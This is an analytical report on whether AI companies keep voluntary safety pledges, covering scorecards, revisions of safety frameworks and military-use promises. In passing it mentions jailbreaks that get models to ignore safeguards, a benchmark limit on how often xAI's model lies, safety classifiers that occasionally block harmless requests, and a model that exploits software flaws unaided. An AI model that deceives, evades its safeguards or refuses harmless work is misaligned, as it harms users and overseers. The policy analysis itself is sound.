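OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

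Wang and colleagues give the overall average as 52 percent in the abstract on the journal's website, 54 percent in the abstract of the published paper and 53 percent in a longer version. The best figure is 53 percent, because the individual scores in their table add up to 256 of 480 possible points. If every commitment counted equally, the average would fall to 49 percent, because the commitment to public reporting has nearly a quarter of the indicators and companies did fairly well on it.

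Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two out of three points each. The average was 17 percent, with Palantir counted among the eleven. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 23 percent, because Palantir has full marks in one of its tables.

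Some of the zeros are also less alarming than they look. The commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and Meta, IBM and Stability AI released the weights of the models that Wang and colleagues scored, so it applied to those models only until then. Other signatories mostly don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues concede that the commitment made little sense for them.

The eight companies with no flagship model that produced audio or images received all four watermarking points by default, whereas a company with few model weights to protect scored zero on the commitment to secure them. Without the four default points, Anthropic's score drops from 80 to 77 percent and IBM's from 53 to 46.

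### From a sentence to a percentage

The commitment on reporting flaws is short enough to follow through the whole method. The companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for reports of weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which reward people who find faults in a company's software and report them responsibly.

Wang and colleagues made one indicator from each half of the sentence. A company earned the first point if it had a scheme that was open to outsiders, rewarded reports of safety problems in the company's main model, and had enough public information for others to judge it. The company earned the second point if it had extended an existing scheme to AI.

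Google extended an existing scheme to cover attacks on generative AI. It got the second point but not the first, for a score of 50 percent. Adobe, Amazon and Meta scored 50 percent in the same way, and Inflection scored 50 percent with a new scheme. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got both points, and the other eight companies got none. Together, the companies earned 11 of 32 possible points, or 34 percent.

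But the companies had promised to do one thing or the other. Google's extension satisfied the literal wording, and every other company that got at least one point also satisfied it. On that reading, half the companies kept the commitment in full, and the average score is 50 percent.

Vague wording can also make a promise too easy to keep. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said that even such a limited bounty arguably complied. Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points on evidence from a few months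 later. OpenAI may have improved the bounty by then, or the scorers may have judged it more generously.

The commitment on risks to society left even more to the scorers' judgement. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues counted a team as empowered if the company named it and showed that it had enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection qualified. For protecting children, they gave Meta a point because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another scorer could have given Meta zero because of the encryption, and the commitment's wording gives no way to decide which score is right.

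It is also unclear which models the pledges covered. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, while the September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored one flagship model for each company. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that the text Microsoft had signed arguably did not cover.

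Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (76 percent). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people who each answered yes at random to about half the questions would agree about half the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements, which it attributed largely to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation. The team first recommends that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

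### Disclosure, baselines and selection

A lack of public evidence is a weak sign that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish. A company could fulfill the other seven without publishing anything and score zero on all of them. For example, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that outsiders had red-teamed Amazon's models. In January 2025, Amazon told the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, that it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for biological, chemical and other risks (Amazon, 2025). Amazon might have earned the point by publishing a fuller account a month earlier.

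Publication is also weak evidence of quality. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. An insider told the Post that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues scored a later model, o1, so the report doesn't contradict their result. Still, a yes-or-no indicator can't distinguish rushed testing from careful testing.

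The scores have no baseline, so companies get credit for things they would have done anyway. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise. Salesforce got its point on protecting children for its role in a task force, but the source for that role is from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed their conduct.

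The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, although both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for everyone else. The two comparisons largely overlap, because all six Forum members were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, so signing early did not guarantee a high score.

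Companies earned some points just for being Forum members, because the scorers accepted membership as evidence that companies share information about risks. But removing the two indicators that counted membership narrows the gap between members and non-members only from 34 points to about 30. Most of the gap probably reflects selection, since the Forum's members are large or specialised developers that already had people to test models and write about the tests.

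### Other scorecards

Other scorecards cover different promises and companies. The table shows their results beside the White House scores for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework | G7 Hiroshima report | White House score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Published | Submitted | 80% |
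| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Published | Submitted | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Published | Submitted | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Published | None | 67% |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− (0.88) | Signed, not published | None | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | Did not sign | None | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Published | None | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Did not sign | None | Did not sign |
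| Mistral | F (0.33) | Signed, not published | None | Did not sign |

By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, five of the seven Seoul signatories in the table had published a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai had not, nor had the two non-signatories.

The publication dates weaken the case that signing the pledge led companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, well before the summit, so the pledge can't explain them. Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit and may have been preparing for it. Meta published a framework and xAI a draft in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, so these two companies are the most likely to have acted because of their promise.

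The G7's Hiroshima process asks developers of advanced AI to fill in a questionnaire about their safety and governance practices, and the OECD has published the answers since 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, although all three are based in G7 countries. Taking part shows some willingness to be open, but the index doesn't check whether the answers are true.

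At a security conference in February 2024, technology companies signed the Munich accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Soon afterwards, the Brennan Center (2024) described the accord's eight pledges as "entirely unenforceable". A year later, the centre's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the 27 signatories had reported about their own progress. They had three opportunities to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and a request from the centre. About 85 percent gave Warner some information, but each of the other two drew reports from fewer than half. On average, companies' reports addressed only 66 percent of the commitments.

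In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center took the companies at their word and rated each commitment as met, partially met or not met, keeping a company's best rating from the three reports. It counted missing reports as "not met", and these accounted for about two-thirds of the "not met" ratings. The centre was more careful than Wang and colleagues about commitments that didn't apply. For the chip designer Arm, for instance, it marked them as not applicable instead of awarding or withholding credit.

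Adobe's results show the same weakness in how this method handles baselines. In the detailed ratings, the Brennan Center (2025) judged that Adobe had met four commitments, partially met three and failed one. One commitment it met was to develop technology for identifying AI content. Part of the evidence was that Adobe had co-founded two groups working on such technology in 2019, five years before the accord.

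The accord's title limited it to the 2024 elections. In June 2026, Verified Voting (2026), an American election-security group, published an open letter asking companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to issue regular transparency reports.

The AI Safety Index grades companies on much more than their promises. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, harms that have already happened, and plans for controlling far more capable AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best from A to F, each deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic received the highest, a C+.

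This method relies openly on judgement, which lets reviewers consider things a checklist would miss. For example, they gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. The index leaves out the protection of model weights because companies disclose so little about it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored undisclosed protections as zero.

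The index is a poor test of whether pledges work, however, because it gives some credit for making them. Its indicators include signing the Seoul commitments and signing the EU's code of practice. Some companies without a safety framework got slightly better grades for safety frameworks because they had signed relevant commitments. Two more indicators are whether companies answered the institute's own survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence.

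Its main advantage is that the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can follow companies over time. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But xAI left the survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition, so part of its fall may be due to less disclosure rather than worse conduct.

### How to measure constraint

To test whether a pledge constrains companies, a study would need to repeatedly measure companies that signed and similar companies that didn't, starting well before anyone signed. Suppose outside experts tested 30 percent of the signatories' new models before the pledge and 60 percent afterwards, while the share among non-signatories rose from 20 to 35 percent.

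Signatories improved by 30 percentage points after the pledge, while non-signatories improved by 15 without one. The best estimate of the pledge's effect is therefore the difference, 15 points. Comparing the two groups only after the pledge would suggest an effect of 25 points, and comparing signatories only with their own past would suggest 30. The better method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the pledge. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the two groups improved at the same pace in earlier years.

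For the White House commitments, the measurements should begin by early 2022, since companies may have changed their conduct while negotiating them. Dated model documentation and archived web pages could supply some of the data. Researchers would also need confidential access to testing records and budgets at companies in both groups, because with public sources alone they would again be measuring disclosure rather than conduct.

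The hardest part would be finding comparable non-signatories, because most of the leading American developers signed in 2023. Apple could serve as a comparison until it signed a year later, but it is a single, unusually secretive company. With 16 signatories in all, researchers would probably detect only a large effect.

Comparisons within a company would avoid some of these problems. In the White House commitments, companies promised watermarks or similar marks for audio and images, but not for text. If the promise mattered, they should have made faster progress on audio and images than on text, after allowing for text being harder to mark. Google told the Brennan Center, in a reply sent the same month as Amazon's, that it had extended its watermarking tool to text. This is a small sign that Google had other reasons to work on watermarks, though the pledge may also have encouraged the work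 in general.

A government could get much better evidence by randomising its invitations. If it planned to approach 40 companies, it could draw lots to choose 20 to invite now and invite the others a year later. Researchers would compare all 20 early invitees, including any that refused to sign, with the 20 still waiting. Because the groups were chosen by chance, the companies' decisions about signing could not bias the comparison. Suppose half the early invitees signed, and outside testing rose by 10 points more among all 20 early invitees than among those waiting. If the invitation had no effect on companies that refused, signing raised testing by about 20 points among those that accepted. A government would be reluctant to leave the leading developers out for a year, but it could invite them all immediately and draw lots among the smaller ones.

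## Safety frameworks and their revision

A company can keep its Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework while promising very little in it, and it can revise the framework a year later to promise even less. But frameworks have an advantage over most AI pledges as evidence because they come in dated versions, so an outsider can compare two versions and see which rules a company dropped.

### From a dangerous capability to a decision

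Anthropic published the first framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, and many companies modelled theirs on it. Version 2.2 (2025) shows how the rules lead to a decision.

The company first names a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then sets a threshold for that capability. A model crosses the threshold for these weapons if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use one.

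Anthropic must fully assess a model if it has four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or if six months of refinements have accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic then has to make the case that the model is well below the threshold. If it can't, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

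A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from thieves who don't work for a government. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic has to reduce the risk another way. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to pause training any equally capable model until its own security was adequate.

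Anthropic's own executives make most of these decisions. The table shows the arrangements in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.

| Step | Who decides | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Name a capability and set its threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | The Trust, which the board consults |
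| Test the model and draft a Risk Report | Anthropic's own experts | Separate internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Judge the safeguards and decide whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, who can read the full report and complain anonymously; the board and the Trust, which learn of the decision afterwards |
| Go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks | The board and the Trust must also approve | Staff, as above |

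Outsiders have the least power. Anthropic has to obtain a published outside review only if a report both covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and leaves out important information. The reviewers can criticise a decision but can't block it.

Objectors at other companies have even fewer formal checks to rely on. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found neither a defined decision-maker nor an oversight body at xAI.

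### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from these frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent.

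| Area | Median score | Score from copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis, such as thresholds and tolerable levels of risk | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues take the gap as a sign that companies could do much better under current conditions. But some of the gap arises simply from combining different lists. If twelve equally careful companies each wrote down a random fifth of all good practices, each would score 20 percent, while a company that copied every practice from all twelve would score about 93 percent. The actual combined score of 54 percent is low by comparison, which suggests that the companies mostly promise the same things and leave out the same things.

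The frameworks do not specify how much risk the companies will accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on this, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" with no method for measuring severity. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies got no credit for internal audits.

One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also lead author on the proposal that supplied the scoring criteria, and other experts might have chosen different ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only what companies had written, so a company could raise its score with promises it never meant to keep.

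### Changes that companies did not announce

A revision can make a framework's score out of date, and readers may not notice what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much companies tell readers about their revisions. Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Anthropic had issued nine, most recently version 3.4 in July 2026.

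Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions and coded 710 entries, including new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what a test result would lead to. Rewording alone did not count. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would learn about each material change.

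Three examples show how the coding worked. Meta said in its account that its rule for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded the change as announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework's shortcomings every six months and now promises one at least every twelve months. Zhu coded this change as partially announced because Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its account but didn't give the direction. OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Zhu coded this change as silent because OpenAI mentioned neither point in its account.

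Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
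| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

Companies clearly announced 36 percent of the changes and said nothing about 30 percent. Zhu's headline figure of 64 percent silent changes also includes those that were partially announced. xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them.

Longer accounts were not much more informative. In its account of version 3.0, which ran to more than 14,000 words, Anthropic clearly announced only a third of the changes. The account did not mention, for example, that the company had dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A redline, or copy with every edit marked, would have shown this. Anthropic has published redlines for five other revisions, but its list of versions has none for 3.0, the largest revision.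 In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an edited file that kept the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that match but do not exceed the most capable ones.

Zhu also found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to about 48 percent, though a new commitment may matter much less than one a company dropped. Each commitment counts equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

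Companies failed to announce 70 percent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu connects this with Meyer and Rowan's work on decoupling, since an organisation that cares about its image has reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. But companies left weakenings unmentioned only slightly more often than strengthenings (33 percent compared with 30 percent), so the gap seems to come mostly from describing weakenings more vaguely.

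The distinction between vague and clear announcements is also the least reliable part of the coding. Anthropic's model Claude coded the changes first, Zhu reviewed many of its decisions, and further runs of Claude checked the results. No other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the headline figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Two other Claude models then coded a sample, and they agreed with Zhu about announcements too rarely to meet a common standard for even tentative conclusions.

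The headline figure also depends on how finely one divides a document. It drops to 49 percent if a whole section counts as announced whenever the company clearly announced any change in it. Zhu has no comparable figure for another industry, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at announcing changes. Anyone can still find a "silent" change by comparing the old and new texts, and the study measures how much of that work companies leave to their readers.

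### Three rewritten promises

Changes at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI show how differently companies explain a weaker promise.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if the required security is not ready | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | A long public account |
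| OpenAI, April 2025 | No allowance for what rivals do | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them | An item in the list of changes |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outsiders test the safeguards | No firm promise that outsiders will do the testing | None |

Anthropic had begun to weaken its promise to pause well before 2026. In 2023 the company committed to pausing development or delaying releases whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024 it replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, where the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was partly right, since the policy still required a pause in training in some cases.

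The promise was also never as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The first version had a narrower exception for extreme emergencies. By their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals did less, but under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it is clearly ahead.

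Under Version 3.0, Anthropic therefore does not promise to delay when it has close rivals and some of them are careless, which is the situation it gives as its reason for the change. In that situation it promises to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and to get approval from the board and the Trust. It still promises to delay when it has a clear lead or when every close rival is careful too, which are the cases in which a delay would hurt it least.

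OpenAI's clause does much the same as Anthropic's old footnote, and OpenAI announced it. But the same revision contained a footnote that was not in OpenAI's list of changes. Under this footnote, a model derived from one below the "High" danger threshold, for example by further training, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

xAI weakened its framework in 17 ways in a single revision, including on outside testing. In December 2025, the company required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty, before release. By June 2026, a later revision had replaced this limit with a general statement that xAI would decide whether each risk was acceptable. The old limit was very generous, but outsiders could have checked whether a model met it.

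### Whether the goalposts moved

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, which they called a "moving goalpost". One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel feared a race to the bottom if every company used the others as an excuse. The panel wanted companies to treat the promise to pause as a red line whatever their competitors did, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change.

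Some critics felt personally misled. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter said people had made career decisions based on the promise.

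In its published defence, Anthropic argues that pausing alone would not make the world safer. It says that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument to Time magazine, saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

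*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a fuller defence. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic, though the views are his own. He argues that the early promises were badly calibrated because they were based on what would make the risk low, without regard to what a company could achieve. The next level of safeguards would probably have required protection against theft by governments. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that within the two years or so in which Anthropic might need it, short of stopping development or slowing it drastically.

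Karnofsky also thinks the old rules put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company would have to pause if it declared that one had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest now that a bad finding no longer leads automatically to a pause.

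This problem is real, but instead of removing the consequence, Anthropic could have kept the promise and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic considers outside review experimental because few organisations are equipped to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help such organisations grow by committing to work with them. They also suggest modest promises that the company could keep whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

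Karnofsky's description of the pressure is also hard to reconcile with his view that no leading company would ever have paused for long because of such a policy. If everyone at Anthropic had shared that view, declaring a threshold crossed would have caused little worry. The pressure suggests that staff expected the declaration to hurt the company, through either a real pause or an embarrassing rewrite of the policy. The promise may therefore have constrained Anthropic somewhat, even if the company would have broken it in the end.

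Still, openly dropping a promise is better than leaving one in place that the company doesn't intend to honour. Williams and Freund came to this view after a negative first reaction, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers it more honest to break the commitments officially now than silently later. Outsiders can at least adjust their plans if they know a promise is gone. But the change also means that people who relied on the earlier policy understood Anthropic's intentions less well than they thought, and they have reason to discount its new promises until it has kept some that go against its interests.

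The rewrite has had a fairly small effect on Anthropic's standing with the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers still gave its framework the best grade of any company, a B−. The earlier model of signing predicts that companies will revise a burdensome promise when the consequences are this small. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

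### Two decisions to hold back

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Karnofsky, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not found that the model was dangerous, and nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The requirement to treat doubtful cases as dangerous seems to have made a difference, because a rule that required proof of danger would not have applied.

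The safeguards took a lot of staff time and sometimes annoyed customers. They include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with weapons and occasionally block harmless requests. Many departments had to cooperate to run the classifiers cheaply, handle requests for exemptions and make sure other companies selling access to Claude also used the classifiers.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something very like its policy. He says that researchers worked on the classifiers largely because of the policy, and that the Responsible Scaling Officer used it to coordinate people who had other priorities. Outsiders usually lack such inside evidence of what a company would otherwise have done. Karnofsky is not neutral, and a LessWrong commenter complained that few critics had mentioned his financial interest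 in Anthropic. But he also describes the policy's failures at length and doubts whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort, so his account doesn't seem promotional.

The policy's effect on security was more mixed. On 14 May 2025, days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a foreign state. The company argued that the main danger came from jailbreaks, not theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had thought the standard required protection even against skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic added controls on how much data could leave its systems, but he thinks it would probably have met the narrower standard without them. The framework led to extra security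 work, but the company also moved the standard closer to what it could achieve.

A framework is a much less likely explanation for Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and it had found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations. It did not offer the public a comparable model until June, after adding safeguards, so it presumably gave up two months of sales.

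Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, five days before Anthropic published its assessment of the model's hacking abilities. Zhu found only five material changes in Version 3.1, one of which was a new commitment. The policy doesn't appear to have required the restriction, although the Responsible Scaling Officer still had to approve major releases.

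Version 2.2 had come closer to calling for a limited release. Cyberattacks were the only entry on its list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and in that entry Anthropic said it would consider tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic deleted the list in February 2026, then limited access to a model in a very similar way two months later. The danger was obvious by then, and a wave of attacks using the model would have badly damaged Anthropic's standing with customers and governments, so it had strong reasons to hold the model back whatever its policy required.

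## Pledges on military use under pressure

Promises about military use are a better test of whether pledges constrain companies than Anthropic's handling of Mythos, because keeping them could mean turning away a very large customer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each ruled out some military uses of their AI, and each later stood to earn more from the Pentagon by relaxing those limits.

| Company | Promise | Pressure | Decision | Cost |
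|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Military cloud contracts; rivals' defence work | Left one large bid in 2018; deleted the promise in 2025 | A chance at a contract worth up to $10 billion; later, some bad publicity |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use of its models | Interest from defence agencies and contractors | Deleted the phrase in 2024 | A few days of critical coverage |
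| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans, no fully autonomous weapons | An ultimatum from the Pentagon | Refused in 2026 | An agreement worth up to $200 million, then a blacklisting |

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Most Google staff learned of the contract in early 2018. Several thousand signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would let the contract lapse. Days later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

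It is unclear whether that sentence would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in a video does not itself injure anyone, and Google described its work as non-offensive, but whether the labels "directly facilitate" injury depends on what the military does with them. Pichai also said Google would go on working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

The best evidence that the promise constrained Google comes from October 2018, when the company withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked government certifications for parts of the work. Amazon was the favourite, so Google probably gave up a modest chance of winning. In 2022, with the list still in force, Google accepted a share of the successor contract,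 and the wording was loose enough to allow either decision.

Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but names no application that it will refuse. Some employees objected, though they had less leverage than in 2018. In 2024, Google had fired dozens of workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

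That summer the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic got the same terms as Google while its usage policy still prohibited autonomous weapons. A company could apparently keep a narrow limit at that point and still be paid, so Google's agreement may not have been a reward for deleting its promise. Google deleted it before the Pentagon had publicly demanded anything of the kind.

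### OpenAI's usage policy

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. That month, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had dropped the phrase "military and warfare". The policy still barred customers from using the models to hurt people or to "develop or use weapons". OpenAI said the rewrite made the policy clearer, and told reporters it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

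OpenAI's old ban on military use was easy to check, because a contract with an army would have shown a breach. The ban that remained depends on what counts as helping to develop or use a weapon. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence manufacturer, to improve systems that protect troops from hostile drones. The old ban would clearly have excluded this, but under the remaining one OpenAI could say that it was defending people against weapons. Its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon followed in June 2025 and covered "warfighting" as well as office work.

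OpenAI had a precise rule and dropped it with little difficulty. No customer had publicly threatened the company, and few outsiders were watching the page that stated the rule.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Much of the evidence on Anthropic's dispute comes from uncontested facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and did not treat these limits as a security risk.

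In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

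In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance that worried him. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely", because he considered current models too unreliable. He said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

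On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger in one threat and Claude as essential in the other. Amodei refused on 26 February.

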